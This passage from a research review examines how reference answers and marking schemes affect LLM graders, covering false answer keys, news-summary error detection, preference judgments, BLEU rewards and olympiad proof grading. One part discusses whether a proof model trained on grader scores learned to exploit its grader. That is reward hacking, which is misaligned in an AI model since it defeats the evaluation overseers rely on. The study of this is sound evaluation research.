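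The first of these tests also gives a reason to be cautious about references that a grader writes itself. A grader follows a false reference most closely when it already shares the mistake, and in that case the reference doesn't conflict with the grader's own answer.

### Larger models are no better, but reasoning models are

*Judging Against the Reference* reports that the problem persists as models become more capable. Its own figures support this for size. Averaged over the four datasets, random swaps lowered accuracy by 26 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 29 points for the 32B version and 26 points for the 72B version. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

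The claim does not hold for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. The ten other graders lost 26 to 36 points on average, while the three reasoning models lost 17 (Qwen 3 4B), 7 (Qwen 3 30B) and 2 (GPT-5). GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, but each Qwen 3 model comes in a reasoning and an ordinary version of the same size, which allows a closer comparison. Reasoning reduced the 30B model's loss from 30 points to 7, and the 4B model's from 26 to 17. The 4B reasoning model still lost 40 points on SciQ, so reasoning does not always prevent a large loss.

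Asking an ordinary model to reason is not an adequate substitute. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, its loss from random swaps on SciQ grew from 48.7 points to 66.2, though its losses from plausible swaps shrank on all four datasets. They read 50 explanations from cases where step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had explicitly rejected the reference. In one, the false reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The model wrote that the enemy should be Shere Khan and that the answer repeated the reference's error.

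Telling GPT-4o to judge by the reference alone helped more, but still left a loss of 34.1 points on SciQ. Showing it examples of swapped references made almost no difference on that dataset. Another widely used grading prompt increased the loss to 74.3 points, so the size of the effect depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model.

### Following the reference or being right

Under the study's rule, GPT-4o was wrong to reject Bing Russell, even though its verdict was factually correct about *The Jungle Book*. A false reference always reverses which verdict counts as correct in the experiment, so a grader's factual accuracy is 100% minus its accuracy under the rule. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-5 graded as instructed 95% of the time, so its verdicts were right about the science 5% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the worst graders under the rule, was right about the science 65% of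 the time.

There are good reasons to want a grader to follow the reference even when its own answer differs. The reference may contain news more recent than the model's training, such as the winner of an election, or the test may deliberately use a fictional world. A benchmark is also hard to interpret if each grader uses its own answers instead of the key. But a grader that always follows the reference would enforce every wrong answer in MT-Bench's key, and Krumdick and colleagues describe GPT-4o's defense of annuities as *correctly* grading the response.

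Whether a grader should defer to the reference depends on which is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. Suppose that 5% of references are wrong, that the grader would get 10% of the questions wrong on its own, and that these errors are unrelated. The reference is then right in about two-thirds of disagreements, so the grader should defer to it. If the grader's error rate falls to 2%, the reference is right in just over a quarter of them. An answer key that made an older grader more accurate can therefore make a newer one less accurate, unless someone improves the key.

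Random swaps are an extreme test of this choice. A real answer key is unlikely to give 126 as the number of University of California campuses, and a human marker who saw that would probably suspect a typing error. Plausible swaps are closer to the mistakes in real keys, and most graders followed them much more readily. On PopQA, for instance, Llama 3.3 70B lost 13.5 points with random swaps but only 0.2 with plausible ones. This is good performance by the study's rule, but it also means that graders are least likely to resist the kind of false reference they will meet in practice.

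GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest of the thirteen graders, so the experiment can't show whether 2026 models follow references as closely. There is also little evidence on how much newer graders gain from references. *L2-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on language-teaching tasks. A prompt with a reference ranked as high as a plain prompt or higher, but a prompt that combined a reference with step-by-step reasoning ranked below both. These tasks don't have single right answers, so the result may not apply to factual questions.

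The human markers in *No Free Labels* graded by the reference and used the notes box to report errors in it. A grader that can return only "correct" or "incorrect" can't do both, so whoever reads its verdicts can't tell whether a response marked "incorrect" is wrong or only disagrees with the reference.

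## Does a reference help or harm when many answers are acceptable?

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, a correct reference made a grader much worse at spotting errors in news summaries, while in the other, references made graders better at choosing between two responses to an instruction. The studies differ in what the graders had to decide, what else they could see, and how open-ended the tasks were.

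### A good summary beside the article

Kumar and colleagues used FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people have marked each sentence as accurate or not. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each summary and listed its errors. The researchers gave it the summary alone or with a human-written reference summary, the original article, or both. They scored the grader on 320 sentences with errors and 312 without.

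| Shown with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, the grader flagged nearly everything, so it did little better than chance. Giving it the article stopped most of the false alarms, but adding the reference brought most of them back: the grader caught about 28 more errors but also flagged about 120 more correct sentences. Two repeat runs with both texts gave balanced accuracies of 0.619 and 0.627, so the loss was not limited to one run.

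An invented example shows the likely mechanism. An article reports that a council will close a library in May, that this will save £200,000 a year, and that 3,000 residents have signed a petition against it. The reference summary mentions the closure and the saving, while the candidate summary mentions the closure and the petition. A grader that checks the candidate against the reference instead of the article will not find the petition, and may report it as made up.

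Kumar and colleagues believe this is what happened. They also suggest that the grader relied on the reference even when it had the article because two summaries are similar in length and shape, and so easy to compare, whereas checking a claim against an article means finding the right passage first. They acknowledge that this explanation is conjecture, but it fits the false alarm rate with both texts, which was closer to the rate with the reference alone than with the article alone.

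Another of their experiments suggests that other documents can cause the same problem. The grader checked answers that another model had based on retrieved passages. It made 12.4 false accusations per error-free answer with no passages, 7.5 with the right passages, and 20.9 with passages for a different question. The grader seems to have treated whatever document it received as the complete evidence, and any fact missing from that document as an error. If so, the reference summary did harm because it left things out, whether or not the grader preferred its wording. This is still dissimilarity bias, since good sentences lost credit for differing from the reference.

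The published false alarm rates, 31% with the article and 70% with both texts, are probably higher than a single reading would produce. The grader read each summary three times, and a complaint counted if it appeared in any reading. If the readings were independent, the rates for one reading would be about 12% and 33%. The readings were surely not independent, so the true single-reading rates lie between these figures and the published ones. The reference does substantial harm at either end of that range.

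The summary experiment used one collection and one grader, and all three researchers list the company Hosho as their affiliation. They had predicted that the reference would do worse than the article and would weaken it, but their record of these predictions is private. The prompts differed only in the added material, so the grader probably had little guidance on how to use a reference. Telling the grader that the reference was one of many acceptable summaries might have prevented some of the harm.

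A reference greatly improved grading on HaluEval's single-answer questions. Even when the grader already had a passage containing the answer, adding the reference raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. The grader caught 88.2% of fabricated answers with the reference alone and 85.0% with the passage alone. On such questions, a grader that treats differences from the reference as errors will usually be right.

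A grader may also generate its own reference. The HaluEval grader flagged 20% of correct answers when it was given only the answer, and 54% when it was also given the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that, given the question, the grader generated its own answer and marked down any that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

### More detail than the official answer

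Some questions have one right conclusion but allow answers of very different length and detail. *Beyond Case Law* used questions that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's replies as references. GPT-4o both answered the questions and graded the answers, and it graded more strictly than the human raters did.

Most of the wrongly rejected answers were to questions with a short official reply, and the grader tended to penalize them for being more specific than the reply. The grader had only the reply, while the human raters also had the relevant regulations and could check the extra detail. For example, if the reply says that a corridor counts toward the floor area, and an answer also cites the clause that defines floor area, the grader can't tell whether the clause is the right one.

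This resembles the result with the news summaries, but the evidence is weaker. The study didn't test a grader without a reference, so GPT-4o might have been just as strict without one. The researchers also attribute some rejections to vagueness but don't report how many.

### Choosing the better of two responses

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested references on 1,385 pairs of responses with known human preferences. The pairs came from five datasets, including MT-Bench, a set of summaries written to specific instructions, and part of *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday instructions. GPT-4o wrote a reference for each instruction. Eleven smaller models then picked the better response in each pair, and their accuracy was the share of picks that matched the human choice.

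The graders averaged 73.7% with the researchers' own prompt and no reference, and 79.1% with a reference and explicit guidance on how to use it. The guidance mattered, because two older prompts that included a reference but explained less about its use scored only 74.0% and 74.8%.

The guided prompt instructs graders to check facts against the reference, work out why it is a good response, and compare how closely each candidate matches it. It also includes a rule that extraneous content which "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output should be discouraged". This rule encourages the same behavior that hurt the news and legal graders, yet accuracy rose. The prompt without a reference already called for brief responses, so the rule may mainly have shown graders how brief a good response could be.

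In a third version, the prompt told graders to pick the response more similar to the reference. They averaged 77.7%, achieving about three-quarters of the full gain. This may not show that exemplars work by giving graders a pattern to match, because the prompt also told them to ignore shared words and formatting if a response did not do what the instruction asked. In many pairs, one response looked attractive but failed to follow the instruction, so the response that resembled a successful answer was usually the better one.

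GPT-4o, which already judged well without a reference, did worse when told to pick the response more similar to the reference. Its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 84.6%, whereas using its own references with the guided prompt raised it to 87.6%. Among the 11 smaller graders, Mistral 7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6% with the guided prompt, while Llama 3.1 70B barely changed (85.6% to 85.9%) and Qwen 2.5 14B got slightly worse (83.3% to 82.4%). The average gain may also be smaller than the reported 5.4 points, because the accuracies reported for individual graders average 75.8% without a reference and 80.0% with one, a gain of 4.2 points.

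Better references might still help a strong grader. On a dataset of deliberately misleading responses, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% with its own references to 88.4% after an expert corrected some of them. But the expert corrected only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so any changed verdict could only raise its score. The gains of 1.8 to 1.9 points for three other graders are more convincing, although those graders had probably made some of the same mistakes.

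The datasets also contained relatively few close calls. Shi and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which all the human raters agreed, and they dropped ties from MT-Bench. They used five of HREF's 11 task types. They left out summarization, which another dataset covered, and also brainstorming and open questions, partly because these were more subjective. These choices made the data cleaner but removed many of the cases in which good responses take different forms.

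### Did the graders agree because they were right?

The references also made the graders agree more often. On average, two graders picked the same response in 76.6% of pairs without a reference and 81.4% with one. Some increase is inevitable when accuracy improves, because two graders who are both right must agree.

If two graders are each right with probability p and make independent errors, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 76.6% figure comes from the researchers' own prompt without a reference, so the matching accuracies are 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with one. With these accuracies, the formula gives a rise in agreement from 61% to 67%. That rise of nearly 6 points is larger than the observed 4.8, so better accuracy could account for the whole increase.

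This comparison is very rough. The graders' errors were clearly not independent, since their agreement was about 15 points higher than the formula predicted in both conditions. The formula also doesn't account for differences between graders or between easy and hard pairs.

We can avoid these assumptions by calculating how often two graders were both wrong. Without a reference, they disagreed on 23.4% of pairs. Exactly one grader was wrong each time, so on average each grader made half of these mistakes, or 11.7% of all pairs. Each grader was wrong on 26.3% of pairs in total, so both must have been wrong on the other 14.6%. With a reference, the same calculation shows that both were wrong on 11.6% of pairs.

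Shared mistakes therefore became less common on all five datasets. On the summaries, they fell from 17.5% of pairs to 15.3%. An exemplar that mostly taught graders to make the same mistakes would have made them more common. The references prevented some errors but did not make the remaining ones any less shared, since when one grader was wrong, another was also wrong about 55% of the time in both conditions.

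The human raters had not seen GPT-4o's references, so they and the AI graders could not have shared a bias toward them. The result is therefore better evidence of a real gain than a comparison with human markers who graded from the same reference. But the gain is an average, so the AI graders could still have done worse on good but unusual responses.

### Which tasks gain from a reference

HREF covers the kinds of task that Shi and colleagues left out. Lyu and colleagues collected 1,752 pairs of responses to 438 instructions, each with a human-written reference. Four people judged each pair without seeing the reference. The researchers measured how often an AI grader's choice matched the most common choice among three of the four.

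They say answers are easy to check in four types of task: questions about a supplied text, extracting information, classification, and reasoning about numbers. Good answers vary in content, detail and tone in four others: brainstorming, open questions, summarization, and combining several documents. The table shows how much a reference changed agreement with people, in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks in each group.

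| Grader | Easily checked answers | Varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +4.6 | +3.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +5.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 7B | −1.1 | −3.2 |

For every grader, the effect of adding a reference was more favorable on the easily checked tasks than on the varied ones. With a reference, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming. Each type of task had only about 160 pairs, so a change of two or three points on one task could easily be chance. The consistent direction across graders is more informative, though all four judged the same pairs, so their results are not fully independent.

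Creative writing doesn't clearly belong to either group. On instructions such as writing a poem about tacos, a reference raised Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with people from 64.1% to 70.3% but lowered the other three graders' agreement by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

In the same data, resemblance to a reference predicts quality better on some tasks than on others. Lyu and colleagues tested ROUGE, a measure of word overlap similar to BLEU, as a grader that picks the response sharing more words with the reference. On questions about a supplied text, it agreed with people 70.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for random choice. The figures were 52.4% and 46.3% on brainstorming, and 55.0% and 50.1% on summarization. Random choice can score below 50% because people could also declare a tie. In the variance model, credit for resemblance improves accuracy only if resemblance is closely enough related to quality,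 and on brainstorming and summarization that relationship seems weak.

The AI graders did more than match words. When Lyu and colleagues asked them to compare a model's response directly with the human-written one, they strongly preferred the model's. Yet their verdicts on pairs of model responses were closer to people's when they had a human reference than when they had one by GPT-4 Turbo, so they could evidently learn something from a text they would have rated lower. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, worked better with references by GPT-4 Turbo. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to models writing in similar styles, which makes their responses more likely to share words with a model's reference.

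### When the grader trains the model

Shi and colleagues also used reference-guided grading to train two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote references for 60,000 instructions, and each small model first learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five new responses to each instruction and graded them itself by comparing them in pairs. The researchers then trained it to favor the response it had rated best over the one it had rated worst.

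The table compares this method with other ways of choosing the best and worst responses. The scores come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an AI grader compares the model's responses with GPT-4's.

| How the responses were rated | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
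| ROUGE overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| By the model, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| By the model, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| By a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The small models did about as well with their own reference-guided verdicts as with scores from a reward model, which is a model trained to score responses, usually from human preferences. They did 2.3 to 5.6 points better with reference-guided verdicts than with verdicts made without a reference.

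With a reference, both models improved substantially on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, Llama also improved considerably, but Qwen improved less. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more thorough training to use a reference well on open-ended tasks, and Llama was the more thoroughly trained of the two. Dissimilarity bias could also explain Qwen's smaller gain, but it is unclear why the bias would not have affected Llama.

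These scores may exaggerate the improvement. If the benchmarks' AI graders favor DeepSeek-V3's style, a model that moves toward that style will score higher even if people wouldn't find its answers more useful. With weaker references from GPT-4o-mini, the benefit ranged from 1.8 points on AlpacaEval to 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard figure is large mainly because the model trained without a reference barely improved on that benchmark in that experiment.

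### Rewarding shared words

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried an even simpler reward, the BLEU score between a response and a reference. BLEU only counts matching words, so it seems a poor reward for training a chatbot.

BLEU, which scores a response by its word overlap with reference answers, predicted human preferences fairly well. On about 900 pairs of chatbot responses, BLEU with five AI-written references matched people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer response and 76.7% and 77.6% for two reward models. With a single reference, agreement depended on which model wrote it. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, while those from a tiny Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length.

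BLEU did relatively well on writing and coding and poorly on mathematics and reasoning, the opposite of what we would expect if references only worked on single-answer tasks. This is probably because a correct formula can look quite different from the reference, while good pieces of writing tend to share many facts and formatting choices. For example, when a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, the figure of 6.1 billion and the two language headings helped the better response get a higher BLEU score.

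Chang and colleagues then trained three models with BLEU as the reward. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 44.6 with BLEU and 45.9 with a reward model, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 33.8 and 36.2, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 31.6. Training the models to imitate the references for the same number of steps worked about as well as BLEU or better, with scores of 45.8, 37.7 and 32.1 respectively. So BLEU is a workable reward, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes better use of a reference than imitation does.

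On creative tasks, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model, so training it to match a single reference did not obviously make its creative writing worse. There is less evidence from human judges. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses, and one judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. These percentages include ties, so the second person may have preferred the other model's responses more often.

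Overlap rewards did much worse in Shi and colleagues' experiment, where both models scored far lower on AlpacaEval when trained with ROUGE than with the reward model. The models had already learned to imitate the references, so they may have had less to gain from a reward for matching the wording. The two experiments also used different measures of overlap and different training methods, so they don't settle how useful such rewards are.

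### Did the responses become more alike?

Quality scores can't show whether training has reduced the variety of a model's answers. A model could score well on the barometer question by clearly explaining the pressure method every time, without ever mentioning the other methods.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) measured variety directly after training a model with reference-based rewards, which came from automatic checks of content and style. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's responses overlap, so a higher score means less variety. The model trained with references scored 24.0, compared with 23.9 for one trained with a reward model and 23.7 for a standard instruction-tuned model. These differences are too small to suggest a real loss of variety.

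But Self-BLEU only measures variety in wording. Five accounts of the pressure method in different words would get a low score, even though they contain one idea. Self-BLEU also compares responses to the same prompt, so it can miss habits that a model repeats across prompts.

*BLEUBERI* reports that after training with BLEU, Qwen 2.5 3B began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!". Fewer than 1% of the references opened with that word, so they can't have taught the model to use it so often. Training with a reward model produced a similar habit, with 70.6% of responses beginning "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think the training method amplified a tendency the model already had, so a loss of variety after training isn't necessarily caused by the references.

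A better test, which neither study ran, would sort responses by their main idea, such as the method for measuring the building, and count how many of those ideas still appear after training.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the graders had different tasks. Kumar and colleagues' grader judged each sentence separately, so every sentence it wrongly faulted counted as an error. When a grader compares two candidates, an unfair penalty doesn't change which one wins if both receive it.

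Suppose two summaries of the library story both mention the petition, which the reference leaves out, and one of them also gets the closing date wrong. A grader that flags everything missing from the reference or in conflict with it will flag one sentence in the accurate summary and two in the other. It is wrong to flag the petition, but it still picks the better summary because it makes that mistake with both. It can pick the wrong one when one summary has more true additions than the other. For example, an accurate summary with two true additions would lose to one that adds nothing and gets the date wrong.

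Shi and colleagues also had graders score each response separately from 1 to 5, and a reference raised the smaller models' accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. The studies still differ, because they then compared the two scores to see which response had won. A grader that scored both responses a point too low would still have picked the same winner.

Whether a reference helps also depends on what information the grader already has. The news article contained all the facts needed to check a summary, so the reference could add only one person's choice of what to include. Most of the graders in Shi and colleagues' study were weaker than the model that wrote their references, so they had more to gain from them. GPT-4o, which used references it had written itself, gained less than a point. A reference can still help when the grader has better evidence, as one did on HaluEval when the grader had the passage.

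The remaining difference is how much good answers can vary. The closest comparison with the news experiment is Shi and colleagues' summaries, where a reference raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%. Each of those summaries had to follow an instruction that could specify its length, style or focus, which rules out many summaries that would be acceptable for an ordinary news article. A reference is more informative when the instructions already specify what a good answer should contain, so the name of the task is a poor guide to whether a reference will help.

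Neither study isolated the cases that matter most for dissimilarity bias. For Shi and colleagues' graders, these are the pairs in which the better response is less like the reference. Accuracy on these pairs could fall while overall accuracy rises. Mathematical proofs offer a cleaner test because an expert can confirm that a proof is valid even when it shares almost nothing with the reference.

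## Can a grader holding one proof credit a different valid proof?

If a grader marks down a valid proof only because the reference proof uses a different method, nobody can defend the low score by saying the answer wasn't good. Unfinished proofs are harder to judge, because experts can reasonably disagree about how much credit they deserve.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematical olympiads, which mark each proof from 0 to 7. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, describe four bands: 0 for an incorrect attempt, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for a nearly complete proof, and 7 for a fully correct one. (This is a different Ma from the one who studied translation judges.)

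### One problem and its seven points

Ma and colleagues print a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad with its reference proof and marking scheme. Students are given a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. They are also told that, for some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k with real coefficients that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. They must prove that P has a non-real root.

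The case n = 3, k = 2 shows the idea. Suppose all three roots a, b and c are real. Then (x − a)(x − b) = x² − (a + b)x + ab divides P, so one of its coefficients must be zero. The leading coefficient is 1, and ab can't be zero because P has a nonzero constant term, so a + b = 0. The same argument gives a + c = 0. Then b = c, but P has no repeated roots, so at least one root is not real.

The reference proof of the general case also assumes that all the roots are real. It has four steps, and the marking scheme gives points for each.

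1. Reduce the problem to the case k = n − 1 (1 point).
2. Divide P by each of its n factors in turn. Each of the n quotients has a zero coefficient, which can't be the first or the last. That leaves n − 2 positions, so two quotients have a zero in the same position (2 points).
3. Deduce that dividing P by both of those factors leaves a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients (2 points).
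4. Prove that no polynomial with distinct real roots has two consecutive zero coefficients (2 points).

The reference proves the last step with either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs. A student could instead use Newton's inequalities. For a polynomial with distinct, nonzero real roots, they imply that the square of every coefficient except the first and last is greater than the product of its two neighbors. Two consecutive zero coefficients would then require 0 to be greater than 0, which is impossible. This argument is sound, but the scheme offers its last 2 points for a "complete Rolle or Descartes proof", so a grader who read it literally would give a perfect solution 5 out of 7. A solution that also avoided the second and third steps would lose more.

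An unfinished proof by an unusual route is harder to credit, because the marking scheme may have no checkpoint that matches its progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference proofs, and the experts who reviewed its early attempts complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one problem from another competition, the official human scheme gave points for the strength of the bound a student had proved, whatever the method, while the AI-written scheme gave points for steps in the official solution. Exam boards face the same choice between stating a principle and listing acceptable answers.

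### What the reference and the marking scheme each add

For their benchmark, ProofBench, Ma and colleagues collected 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, giving 435 proofs. Five experts scored them, all with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a hard university competition. The experts had the reference proofs and marking schemes, but were supposed to treat a scheme as a guide to the expected route and give full credit for valid alternatives. For the 41% of proofs that two experts marked, the two scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

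AI graders then scored the same proofs given the problem alone, or the problem plus the reference, the marking scheme, or both. The table shows the results for o3, the most accurate grader.

| Shown with the proof | Mean absolute error | Average signed error | Within one point of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
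| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

A reference alone reduced the error of all eight graders in the study. It also helped the six main graders rank the three proofs of each problem better, so it did more than make them stricter. The marking scheme helped every grader more than the reference did, though the difference was negligible for Llama 3.1 70B.

Adding the reference to the marking scheme helped only o3. The other seven graders' errors rose by 0.02 to 0.37 points. But the instructions also changed, because graders were told to follow the scheme exactly when they had it alone and to treat it as advice when they had both texts. For a fairer comparison, the researchers gave three graders both texts with a strict version of the prompt. All three had slightly higher errors than with the scheme alone (1.10 versus 1.07 for o3, 1.27 versus 1.23 for o4-mini, and 1.23 versus 1.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro),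 though the differences are within the margin of error. The reference's main steps were already in the scheme, and o3's gain from having both texts may have come from the more flexible wording.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they chose a grader for training a small proof-writing model. Adding a reference proof to the marking scheme raised GPT-OSS-20B's error from 1.19 to 1.26 and slightly raised two other graders' errors, so they left the proof out. They measured error against the scores of a stronger AI grader, Gemini 3 Pro, not human scores.

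### Strict and flexible instructions

The flexible prompt by Ma and colleagues tells the grader to put mathematical validity first. If a proof uses a different valid method, the grader should match each step to the checkpoint that plays the same logical role and not deduct points for a different order or different lemmas. The prompt describes the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that it shows one sufficient proof without ruling out others. Under these instructions, the argument from Newton's inequalities should earn its 2 points. The strict prompt also says that the reference may not be the only valid solution, but it requires the grader to award points according to the scheme.

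| Grader, with both texts | Flexible: mean error | Flexible: signed error | Strict: mean error | Strict: signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | +0.76 | 1.27 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | +0.63 | 1.23 | +0.32 |

The strict wording lowered all three graders' scores by about the same amount, 0.3 to 0.4 points. That made o3, whose scores had been right on average, too harsh, and brought the two generous graders closer to the experts. All three became slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. Strictness seems to have offset leniency without making these graders better at judging which proof was best. This is a simpler explanation than Ma and colleagues' conclusion that strong graders can apply a scheme flexibly while weaker ones need firmer guidance.

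A strict prompt helped a smaller grader more. Qu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on 438 proofs with human scores, and its error was 1.21 with a strict prompt and 1.43 with a flexible one. They compared each proof's score with the average for its problem, so lowering every score equally wouldn't reduce the error.

However, their strict prompt is hard to interpret because a grader can't follow all of its instructions when a proof is unusual. It keeps the phrase about sufficiency and exclusivity, although it includes no reference. It requires the grader to follow the scheme but also to credit alternative methods. It also replaces the flexible prompt's instruction not to "auto-penalize" a proof for omitting a step it doesn't need with an instruction to auto-penalize omitted steps.

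The conflict matters because Qu and colleagues used the grader's scores as rewards. If the grader marked down valid but unusual proofs, the model would learn to avoid them. A human evaluator read a sample of the trained model's proofs and found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit the grader. But that check would not show whether the model had come to use fewer methods.

### Good proofs gained, but few proofs were good

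Proofs that deserved 5 to 7 points scored 0.8 points higher on average when o3 had the reference and marking scheme than when it had neither. If the exemplars had mainly made o3 penalize differences, these valid proofs should have lost marks. Proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points scored lower with the two texts; without them, o3 had given these proofs about 1.7 points too many. In one case, o3 without the texts gave a fluent but wrong Putnam proof 7 points and called it essentially correct. With them, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

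This is good evidence that exemplars help with valid proofs on average, but it doesn't show what happened to the unusual ones. Only 94 of the 435 proofs earned at least 6 points from the experts. Suppose a third of those, about 31, used a different method from the reference, and the grader unfairly took 3 points from each. The mean error over the benchmark would rise by only about 0.2 points, while the reference and scheme together reduced o3's error by 0.7.

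A later test suggests that the harm is limited, at least for some graders. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three newer open-weight graders the ProofBench proofs with a reference but no marking scheme. Of the 94 proofs that the experts had passed, GPT-OSS-120B passed 86% and Gemma 4 31B passed 85%. If 31 of the 94 did use a different method, each of these two graders accepted more than half of those 31, even if every proof it wrongly failed was among them. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed only 61% of the 94. Grayzel didn't test the graders without a reference, so we can't tell whether the reference made DeepSeek so strict.

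### Flawed proofs that look right

Ma and colleagues' final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the reference, the marking scheme and the flexible prompt, and takes the median score. Its mean error was 0.93. It scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. The researchers then read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' score by two points or more.

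One common reason ProofGrader scored a proof too high was that the proof closely followed the structure of the marking scheme, with the expected sections, lemmas and final condition, even though its central claim was false. This is similarity bias toward the marking scheme. Scores were too low when ProofGrader penalized false starts that the writer had later abandoned, counted one flaw twice, or demanded justification for trivial steps. The researchers don't list the use of a different method as a cause of low scores, which is mild evidence against dissimilarity bias, though they weren't specifically looking for it.

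*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test of similarity bias. Claude Opus 4.6 inserted errors into correct reference proofs that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. The rest of each proof could closely paraphrase the reference. Two small models then graded these flawed copies, either with the reference and marking scheme or with neither.

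| Grader | Signed error with neither | Signed error with both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | +0.63 | +3.23 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −3.40 | +1.54 |

When the graders saw the original, they scored the flawed copies higher, by 2.6 points for one grader and 4.9 for the other on a 7-point scale. The larger model had been far too harsh before, so the increase partly corrected its scores, and its typical error fell. The increase made the smaller model's scores too high.

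Both models graded without a separate reasoning phase, and stronger graders did better. In a test of 14 models on 48 hand-made flawed proofs, the reference and scheme improved agreement with experts on average, although GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B agreed with experts more without them. The experiment also lacks flawed proofs that don't resemble the reference, so we can't tell whether the reference and scheme made the small graders generous to copies in particular or to all proofs.

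Ospanov and colleagues reduced this over-scoring by training the two small models on flawed copies paired with their intended scores. When the trained models had both texts, they over-scored such proofs by 0.27 and 0.77 points.

### When the experts use a different marking scheme

The graders in ProofBench used the same marking schemes as the experts, which could account for some of the graders' apparent accuracy. Ma and colleagues checked this by giving o3 the same reference but a new scheme for each problem. Its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new scheme from the same prompt as before, and to 1.20 when o3 wrote it.

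Compared with no exemplar, o3 kept about 70% of its gain, close to the two-thirds kept in the similar test on business questions by Krumdick and colleagues. But much of that gain came from the reference, which hadn't changed. The original scheme had reduced o3's error by 0.37 points more than the reference alone did, while the new schemes reduced it by only 0.17 and 0.13. More than half of the scheme's added benefit therefore depended on using the experts' own version.

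Some of that loss is harmless. Two sensible schemes can split 7 points differently. For example, one might give 1 point for the second step of the polynomial problem and the other 2, so a grader needs the experts' split to match their scores on unfinished proofs. A fully valid proof should get 7 under any sensible scheme, so a loss there would be more worrying, but the researchers don't report how the change affected valid proofs separately.

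### Marked down for a different approach

The most direct report of dissimilarity bias comes from *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which used o3-mini to grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a university course. The model had the rubric and the instructor's solution. The researchers read the cases where it disagreed with the teaching assistants and found that it sometimes compared a student's work directly with the instructor's solution and gave a lower grade if the approach differed significantly.

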